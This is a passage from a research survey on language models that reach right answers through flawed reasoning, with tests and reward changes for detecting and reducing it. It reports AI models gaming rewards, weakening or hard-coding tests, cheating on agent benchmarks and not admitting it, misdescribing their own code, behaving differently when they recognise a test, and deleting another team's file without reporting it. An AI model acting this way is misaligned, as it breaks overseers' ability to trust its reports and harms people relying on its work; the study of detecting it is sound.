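This is because the translator revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not check whether the proof follows the prose. If the prose argument is invalid, the translator can succeed only by departing from it. A reward based on this test would give the wrong factorisation full credit. It would also become less informative as translators improve, because a translator that can prove the theorem unaided will succeed whatever the prose contains.

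The prose and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differ in less obvious ways. One lemma in the prose paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result, and its proof uses a different series. The Lean version of a bound on a term involving pressure contains an extra quantity and comes from a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the prose is wrong.

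The theorem is proved, and the weaker lemma was evidently enough for the Lean proof. But Lean has not checked the stronger lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere must either check the prose proof or use the weaker version, which requires one more derivative.

Translating the accepted Lean proof back into prose doesn't establish whether the original argument was sound, because someone still has to compare the two. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, since the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often translating an ordinary proof goes wrong.

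A stricter reward could require the translator to formalize every intermediate claim in the prose, in the same order, and prove each from the ones before it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite work on translation that preserves a proof's step structure in this way. In the small example, the translator would have to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false, so Lean would reject every attempt. A reader or a judge would still have to confirm that each formal claim matches its sentence. The reward could also miss a bad reason for a true claim, because the Lean proof of that claim may use a better one.

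## Testing whether the model had the answer before it reasoned

Judges, process reward models and proof checkers examine what a model writes, but the written steps may not be the computation that produced the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer in front of each question, disguised as a problem number. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. The model's solution ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 is the correct answer and was the number in front of the question.

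A careful reader would catch that false equation. In another problem, the model had to count the irregular triangles whose corners are also corners of a cube. It first got a wrong result, then seemed to correct itself and answered 24, which was again the number placed before the question. This solution looked reasonable, but when the researchers interrupted the model early in its reasoning and made it answer, it could already give 24.

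Researchers therefore also use tests that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. They change what the model sees, how much it is allowed to write, or how they train it, and then check only its answers.

### Asking for the answer alone

The simplest test is to ask the model to answer without reasoning. Mang and colleagues did this with their small model, using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each token, to list 64 candidate answers per problem. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had written miracle steps (unexplained jumps to a correct result), compared with 63% for other flawed positives.

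They suggest that the model memorised many of these answers during *pretraining*, its initial training on a huge collection of text. When a derivation fails, the model can still give the memorised answer. They also consider whether the problems were easy or the answers guessable.

Easy problems are unlikely to explain the overall figures, because the model was right less than 20% of the time on competition problems such as those in AIME 2024, even with reasoning. But differences in difficulty could still explain the gap between 83% and 63% if the miracle-step problems were among the easier ones.

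Blind guessing is also unlikely, because 64 different integers from 0 to 999 would include a given AIME answer only 6.4% of the time.

Informed guessing is harder to exclude. One AIME problem asks how many integers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates include 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2024. Two fifths of 2024 is 809.6, so a model could reach 809 by trying simple fractions of the limit, without having seen the answer. Mang and colleagues reply that guessing should work much less well on OlympiadBench, because its answers include expressions and functions. They found the correct answer on the list about as often there. That is a reasonable argument that guessing isn't the whole explanation, although some OlympiadBench answers are as simple as 2.

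Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is a likely contributor, but describe its link to miracle steps as a correlation. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training data was collected would give stronger evidence, because memorised answers could not be the reason if the correct answer still appeared as often. An auditor should also run the test on problems the model solves with sound reasoning, to find out whether 83% is unusual.

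### Cutting the reasoning short

The test that exposed the cube solution is called TRACE. Wang and colleagues cut a solution's reasoning at several points, insert the marker that normally ends it, and make the model answer immediately. In mathematics they sample five answers at each point and record the share that earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of that share against the percentage of reasoning kept. An invented example compares two solutions:

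| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Model works the answer out | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The mean approximates the area. TRACE flags a solution if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

In one experiment with leaked answers, TRACE achieved an F1 close to 1.0 in detecting solutions that relied on the leak. A 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. When only about a quarter of the training problems had a leaked answer, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

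To label the solutions for these comparisons, the researchers put a wrong number in front of the question and checked whether the model then failed. This test gives stronger evidence than an early answer because it changes the suspected cause directly. It requires knowing where the leak is, but TRACE can help find it. When the researchers sorted solutions into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, it identified the problem numbers.

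An early answer doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. In the five models studied in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning came after the model could first give its final answer, and much of it checked or rephrased earlier work. A model that solves a problem properly in the first half of its reasoning and spends the rest checking will therefore get a high TRACE score. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems without leaks and adjusting the threshold.

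Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. An invalid step after that point is still a flaw in the text, but it probably did not help produce the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts how often the predicted answer changes during the reasoning, which gives more detail than a single area.

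How much the written steps matter also depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, researchers could read the answer from a model's internal activations well before the model stated it in its text. On GPQA-D, a set of harder science questions, the answer emerged during the reasoning. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer "12" with "3x3+3" in their experiments, the model had to do the calculation in its written reasoning, where the judge could see it. Reading the steps is therefore most informative when the model needs them to reach the answer.

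The method of interruption can also distort the test. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes continue reasoning after the inserted marker, in the answer itself. An answer that follows another page of calculation wasn't available when the reasoning was interrupted. Testers should limit the length of the forced answer and discard any that contain further reasoning.

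### Changing the problem

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the numbers in the problem should make it fail. A program or a person works out the new answer, and the tester compares accuracy on the original and altered versions. Giving the old answer to the new problem is particularly suspicious.

Changing the numbers in a problem exposes some flawed methods but not others. Using the circumference formula to find a circle's area gives the right answer for a radius of 2, but for a radius of 3 it gives 6π instead of 9π. However, a solution that assumes without proof that the triangle of perimeter 12 with the largest area is equilateral will also get the right answer for a perimeter of 18, which is 9√3. Passing the test shows that the method works for other numbers, but the solution may still not justify it.

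Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on common benchmarks when they changed the numbers in the problems. Although it couldn't run code, the model usually wrote Python and made up the output. It stopped doing this when they retold the problems with a different story. They infer that it had seen many solutions with code during pretraining. In these cases, the model seems to have remembered a way of solving such problems, not just their answers.

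Testers can also generate new problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. With the usual chat layout, the Qwen2.5 models became steadily less accurate as the number of steps grew, as one would expect from models that calculate the answers and sometimes make mistakes.

An unsolved problem is the most demanding kind of new problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay by John Pavlus, contrasts two views of machine reasoning. Researchers at Apple had called such reasoning an "illusion of thinking" because accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. But models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. Pavlus considers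 the science far from settled.

The model can't have memorised the solution to the open problem, because nobody had found one before. But the solution doesn't show that the model reached it through the steps it wrote down. Similarly, we can't infer from a model's collapse on some problems how it solved the others.

### Giving only part of the problem

A model that has memorised a problem may be able to finish its text. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

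| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MinervaMath | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B added "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

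This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. The drop on newer problems matters as much as the high score on MATH-500, because some endings are easy to predict. Even Llama completed 5% of LiveMathBench and 10% of AIME 2025 when given 80% of each problem. A tester should therefore include recent problems and a second model family, and remove enough text that the ending isn't obvious.

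A model that can complete the text of a partial problem may still work out the answer, rather than recall it, when it sees the whole question. A model can also remember an answer without remembering the question's exact wording, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on other models. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models showed no sign of memorisation.

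### Training with random rewards

The last test is to train the model with random rewards as a baseline. If the model still improves, the improvement can't come from learning which answers are right. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Training this way rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and often made them worse.

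Training with the substitutes for correct rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was newer than the models' training data. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the larger gains on older problems.

GRPO limits, or *clips*, how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write, even if the rewards carry no information.

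One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code above 90%. Making the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, so the increase in code is a plausible cause of much of the gain from random rewards.

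Wu and colleagues accept that clipping makes a model's already probable outputs more probable, but argue that on MATH-500 these are mostly memorised answers. When they trained the same model on random arithmetic problems they had created, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty, and the researchers also had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers.

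Yan and colleagues looked for memorised answers inside the model. As they trained it with incorrect rewards, it became more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and solutions. They traced the effect to a group of middle layers and could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by adjusting particular neurons there. However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it now solved by writing code. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because scores on it changed so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only 1 of its 272 problems in the test by Wu and colleagues.

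**Stronger models suffer less.** In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause. They calculate that, in their setup, clipping contributes at most about a seventeenth as much to the update as the main term does, and accuracy often rose in runs without it. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 without clipping before its training broke down. Shao and colleagues, however, found that accuracy could rise or fall without clipping.

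They argue that random rewards do less damage when most solutions are right. If c of the G solutions in a group are correct, the useful signal that random rewards destroy is on average

expected loss = c(G − c) ÷ G

For a group of 16 solutions, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are correct, so it shrinks as a model gets stronger only once more than half of the solutions are correct. The loss also equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, so on average no useful signal remains. The formula may explain why some models are more stable than others, but not why they improve.

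*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against all three as complete explanations. The experiments used newly generated arithmetic word problems and copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its original training. One copy started at 13.5% accuracy, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 percentage points. Memorised answers can't explain this gain because the problems were new.

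The researchers then trained two copies on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both copies saw the same number of correct solutions, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned new mathematics from this training, because it had no real questions to answer. Mao and colleagues suggest that the training helped the model make better use of abilities it already had, but acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

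A developer can use random rewards as a baseline without knowing why they raise scores. The developer trains the same starting model on the same problems for the same number of steps, once with the real reward and once with rewards assigned by coin toss, and compares the results. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the difference was 7.7 points, a much better estimate of what the answer key contributed than the full 29.1-point gain with the real reward.

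An understated starting score can also exaggerate the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat template lowered the base model's score on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model already got without the template.

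A single run is not enough to measure the effect of random rewards. Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 26.8 points over eight runs, but it came mainly from four that reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Across twelve copies of the model from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. For a copy from just before that stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by only 4.3. Nearly all of that copy's improvement therefore depended on rewarding the right answers, though the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

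## Finding the same failure in code, science questions and other tasks

Mathematics is probably a mild case of the problem because, as Uesato and colleagues argue, an invalid step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can produce the result being checked for. For example, a coding agent asked to make a failing test suite pass can fix the program or weaken the tests, and weakening the tests is often easier.

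Suppose honest attempts to repair code earn the reward 40% of the time, and attempts that weaken the tests earn it 90% of the time. Then J, the first rate minus the second, is −0.5, and training makes honest repairs rarer. J is rarely negative for a final-answer reward in mathematics.

Rating each action separately removes part of the incentive. If an assistant steers users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, the users' later satisfaction doesn't raise the reward for the steering. But Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes where the measure is reliable and complete. Their example is computer chip layout, where the result can be measured by power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take an expert.

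The tests covered only school mathematics, so the comparison with other tasks is a prediction. The audit in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives that prediction little support, since shortcuts were about as common in chemistry as in mathematics and rarer in physics. The problems also differed in difficulty, so the audit can't confirm the prediction or rule it out.

### Programs that pass their tests

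For code, a test suite takes the place of the answer key. It runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A program that always returns the first number passes both. This is the same kind of luck as using the circumference formula to find the area of a circle of radius 2, but the consequences are worse, because the program will give its users wrong results whenever the largest number isn't first.

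A model can write such a program by mistake or by fitting it to the tests, for instance by storing the expected outputs.

Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accepted 15.30% of a base model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, presumably because the extended tests sometimes check for behaviour that the problem never specified.

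This nearly halves the estimated share of wrong programs that the original tests accept, from 15.3% to 8.3%. Of every 1,000 programs that the extended tests reject, the original tests accept 153, and about 77 of those are actually wrong. Assuming that the 847 programs rejected by both sets of tests are all wrong, the original tests accept 77 of 924 wrong programs, or 8.3%.

The wrong acceptances are also concentrated in a few problems. Sampling 16 programs per problem was enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. An auditor can therefore start with a small sample from every problem, then focus on the suites that look worst.

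Tests for larger coding tasks can also accept incorrect fixes. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix faults in real software projects. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests. It found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure how many tasks a determined attacker could exploit, not how often a model does so in ordinary training.

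Adding tests helps only if the tests are correct. When language models wrote additional tests for such tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference fix. Anyone who adds a test should first run it on a program known to be correct and on one known to be wrong. The supposedly correct program also needs checking, because 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another collection of short problems, are wrong.

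Extra tests also can't distinguish an ordinary bug from a program written to fit the tests, because both fail them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems in which agents can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. They checked three detection methods against human review: held-out tests, a language model judge and a detector of edited test files. The judge identified clear cases of exploitation very well, and held-out tests improved detection only a little. Held-out tests are useful for finding wrong programs, but a judge is better suited to finding programs that exploit the tests.

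The judge has to read the code, not the model's description of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 and at first mistook some reports of cheating for grader errors, because the model's explanations sounded honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered.

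### Puzzles that ask for a rule

Some logic puzzles give a set of labelled objects and ask for the rule behind the labels. In an invented example, six boxes are named A to F. A, C and E have lids and are labelled "safe", while B, D and F have no lids and are labelled "unsafe". A sound answer is "a box is safe if it has a lid". The answer "A, C and E are safe" contains no rule, but it gives every box the right label, so a checker that only compares labels accepts it too.

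Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with such a checker listed the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. This became more common with longer training and more reasoning effort. The reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250.

Renaming the objects can expose the list without anyone reading the reasoning. The survey calls this check an isomorphic verifier because the renamed puzzle has the same structure as the original. In the example, a program swaps the names A and B, C and D, and E and F without changing the boxes, so the boxes with lids are now B, D and F. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about lids is still correct for every box, but the list is wrong for all six.

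When the researchers used this check as the reward, the gap between the reward and the true score stayed near zero. But the check only catches answers that depend on names. Suppose the three safe boxes are small and red, large and blue, and small and green. A model could describe each box in full and join the descriptions with "or". That answer is still a list, but it would pass the check after the boxes are renamed. Adding a large yellow box with a lid would expose it, much as a held-out test exposes a program that stores the expected outputs.

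### Science questions, pictures and multiple choice

The key to a multiple-choice question gives only the correct option, which a model can often guess. Suppose a model reasons validly on half of its attempts at a three-option question and guesses on the rest. A third of the guesses are right, so by the formula from Ye and colleagues, a quarter of its right answers lack valid reasoning. With the same mix of valid reasoning and blind guessing on an AIME question, which has 1,000 possible answers, the share would be 0.1%.

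When a question includes a picture, the model may also misread the picture. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks which of two pairs of magnets exerts the stronger force. The magnets in each pair are 4 cm apart. The model misidentifies the facing poles in the first pair as north and south, which would attract. Both are south poles, so the magnets repel. The model then chooses the second pair, the correct option, because that pair contains a larger magnet.

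Lu and colleagues count this solution as flawed and describe the answer as lucky. That seems too harsh, because the question asks only how strong the force is, and the argument about the larger magnet still works with the poles corrected. The mistake is a harmless slip under the annotation standard given earlier. A designer who wants the model to read pictures accurately may still have good reason to fail the solution.

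In the other, clearer example, a photograph shows four horses. The model overlooks a pale pony on the left, invents a horse partly hidden by a fence, and counts four. Correcting either mistake alone would make the count wrong.

To find out how common such solutions are, the researchers had a model with 8 billion parameters write eight solutions to each of 29,000 questions about pictures, including mathematics problems. Two larger models agreed that 8.9% of the solutions had a right answer but flawed reasoning, which is about 15% of the solutions with right answers. People checked 1,000 of the flagged solutions and confirmed errors in 95.8%.

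Lu and colleagues recommend giving the judge a full reference solution. They tested two judges on solutions that they had already identified as flawed:

| What the judge received | Flaws caught, 32B judge | Flaws caught, 235B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Final answer | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Full solution | 82.0% | 82.1% |

The correct answer alone helped very little. The gain from a full solution is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers chose these test cases partly on the basis that the 32-billion-parameter judge had rejected them when it had a full solution. This favours the last row. Even so, the same judge failed to reject 18% of them when it was tested again. The test also contains no sound solutions, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%.

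Lu and colleagues also trained models to imitate sets of solutions, varying the share that was flawed. When 30% of the solutions were flawed, accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.8 points on two visual mathematics tests but rose slightly on a test of high-resolution images. They suggest that the damage doesn't show on some benchmarks because those benchmarks, too, grade only the chosen option.

### Chess moves and their explanations

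In chess, a program can check much of the reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to supply the answers. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed layout. Each analysis names several candidate moves, predicts how play would continue, estimates the player's chance of winning after each move, and picks the best move. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it for choosing the right move.

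| | After imitation | After rewards for right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% |
| Average error in the stated chance of winning | 31 points | 45 points |
| Predicted continuation matches Stockfish's | 32% | 18% |
| Chosen move has the highest stated chance of winning | 96% | 72% |

The model chose much better moves but explained them worse. Always writing "50%" would give an error of at most 50 points, so an error of 45 points is nearly as bad as the worst possible result for that strategy. In 28% of positions, the model chose a move that its own analysis hadn't rated highest.

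These averages cover all test positions, so they don't give a flawed-positive rate. The model chose a wrong move in 46.6% of positions, and all of its contradictions could have occurred in those positions. But the averages show what happens to explanations when the reward doesn't depend on them. When Kim and colleagues also rewarded accurate claims in the analysis, the model chose the best move about as often (53.6%), and its average error fell to 22 points.

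The fixed layout lets a program easily find each claim by its position in the text and compare it with Stockfish's evaluation, without a language model as judge. Few subjects have a program as reliable as Stockfish, but parts of many solutions can be checked this way, such as the arithmetic in a word problem. On GSM8K, Kim and colleagues again found that rewarding only the final answer improved accuracy but made the intermediate arithmetic worse, so the failure also occurs in mathematics, though perhaps in a milder form.

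### Agents that use computers

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person would. A script often checks the result, but such scripts are brittle and hard to write for thousands of tasks, so developers also use language models to check screenshots. But a screenshot can show a finished slide when the file is unsaved or another slide is incomplete.

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that inspects the computer after the agent stops. One model, the Judge, lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved, a second model, the Probe, opens the relevant files or menus and reports what it finds. The Judge can call the Probe at most twice.

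The main difficulty is deciding what to check. In one task, the agent had to put notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the Judge, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained Judge requested a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the agent had failed.

Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained Judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time. Prompted models, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, reached 68% to 70%, while three methods that used only screenshots reached 63% to 65%. The trained Judge has only 4 billion parameters, so what a judge inspects seems to matter more than its size here.

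Wang and colleagues check the final state of the computer, so their system is better at matching answers but doesn't test the agent's conduct. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. It would pass a check of the free space, and only its record of actions or a check for side effects would reveal the problem.

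Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. They mostly cheated by looking up published solutions or finding the answer in the testing system. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of the logs for the same benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3% figure is lower partly because it also counts failed runs, but the 3.4% figure covers only successful runs and is still about a tenth of the new rate.

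Asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace reading the record of what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

### How often the newest models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal says the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic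 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between models are too large to dismiss as noise, and the best results are very good. But these rates are shares of all runs, whereas the 37.1% Kouremetis found is a share of passes. If an agent passes half its runs, including every run in which it cheats, a cheating rate of 4.1% means 8.2% of its passes are flawed.

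The rates also depend on the scenarios. Gray Swan found equal rates for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but peralice found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, which offers agents obvious shortcuts. In one of that benchmark's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, a low score on a recognisable test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, and auditors should make their scenarios look like real work.

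Agents may also cheat more when they can see their teammates' work. In experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Testing agents alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team that shares its solutions.

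## Changing the reward so that flawed solutions earn less

A developer who can detect flawed positives can also change how training rewards them. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, drop flagged solutions before the model learns from them, replace the final-answer reward with a score for the reasoning, or use step scores only to rank solutions with the same outcome.

Nearly every study of these methods reports more accurate final answers. A biased judge can't inflate this accuracy, because answers are checked against a key, but correct answers reached by flawed reasoning still count as successes. Measuring whether the reasoning improved requires grading the reasoning itself. If the grader is the model that supplied the reward, or the model that the reward model learned from, its grading errors can look like improvements in reasoning.

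### Subtracting a penalty

*FAPO* keeps the answer matcher and adds a trained judge that checks solutions with right answers for flaws. A sound solution gets a reward of +1, a flawed positive gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. The table applies these rewards to the two invented groups of eight solutions used earlier to illustrate GRPO.

| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, flawed and wrong solutions | 1, 2 and 5 | 4, 2 and 2 |
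| Mean reward | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Advantage of each sound solution | +2.12 | +0.90 |
| Advantage of each flawed positive | +0.71 | −0.30 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.71 | −1.51 |

Without the penalty, the flawed positives had advantages of +1.29 in the early group and +0.58 in the late group. With the penalty, training still reinforces them in the early group, but less strongly, and discourages them in the late group.

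The sign changes without anyone setting a schedule. A flawed positive has a reward of 0, so its advantage is negative whenever the group's mean reward is above 0. Each sound solution adds 1 to the total and each wrong answer subtracts 1, so the mean is above 0 exactly when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. For a penalty of any size λ, the advantage of a flawed positive is negative when

sound solutions ÷ wrong answers > 2/λ − 1

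With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 1. With λ = 2, a flawed positive gets the same reward as a wrong answer, and one sound solution in the group is enough to make the flawed positive's advantage negative.

The penalty also helps when every answer in a group is correct, a case where plain GRPO has no effect. In a group of six sound solutions and two flawed positives, plain GRPO gives every solution an advantage of zero. With the penalty, the sound solutions get +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73.

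The penalty has no effect when a group contains no sound solutions. Suppose two solutions are flawed positives and six are wrong. The penalty lowers the reward for the flawed positives from +1 to 0, while the wrong solutions stay at −1. This halves each reward's distance from the group mean, but it also halves the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so each flawed positive still gets an advantage of +1.73. If all eight are flawed positives, every advantage is zero. The penalty therefore can't remove a shortcut that has already replaced every sound solution to a problem.

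The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. Each cell below gives the result without it first.

| Test | Accuracy | Flawed share of right answers, by Qwen3-32B | Flawed solutions among 20 right answers, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 |

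Accuracy also rose on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 28.6% to 33.6%. The third column is weaker evidence than it looks because Qwen3-32B had also labelled the data that trained the judge. In the human check, which avoids this problem, flawed solutions also fell, from 15 to 9 in samples of 60, but that difference could be chance. The small improvement on GPQA-Diamond is unsurprising because its questions are multiple-choice and the judge learned only from mathematics.

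The penalty lengthened training by less than 20%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the judge took 14% of the running time. For another model, whose solutions were about five times as long, it took only 10%, because the judge's output barely grew. These figures don't include training the judge itself.

The main danger is that the judge wrongly flags a sound solution. If this happens to one of the four sound solutions in the late group, its advantage falls from +0.90 to −0.16, so training makes sound reasoning less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a right answer can get a negative advantage when a reward combines correctness with other terms.

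Occasional random false flags are tolerable, as long as the judge flags flawed positives more often than sound solutions. A judge that always flags a particular valid method is worse, because training will teach the model to stop using that method.

### Whether flawed solutions should earn anything at first

The researchers deliberately let flawed positives keep a positive advantage early in training, as stepping stones towards sound solutions. If a flawed positive earned the same as a wrong answer, the model would learn nothing from a group without a sound solution, because all the rewards would be equal. Flawed solutions may also contain valid steps that are useful later.

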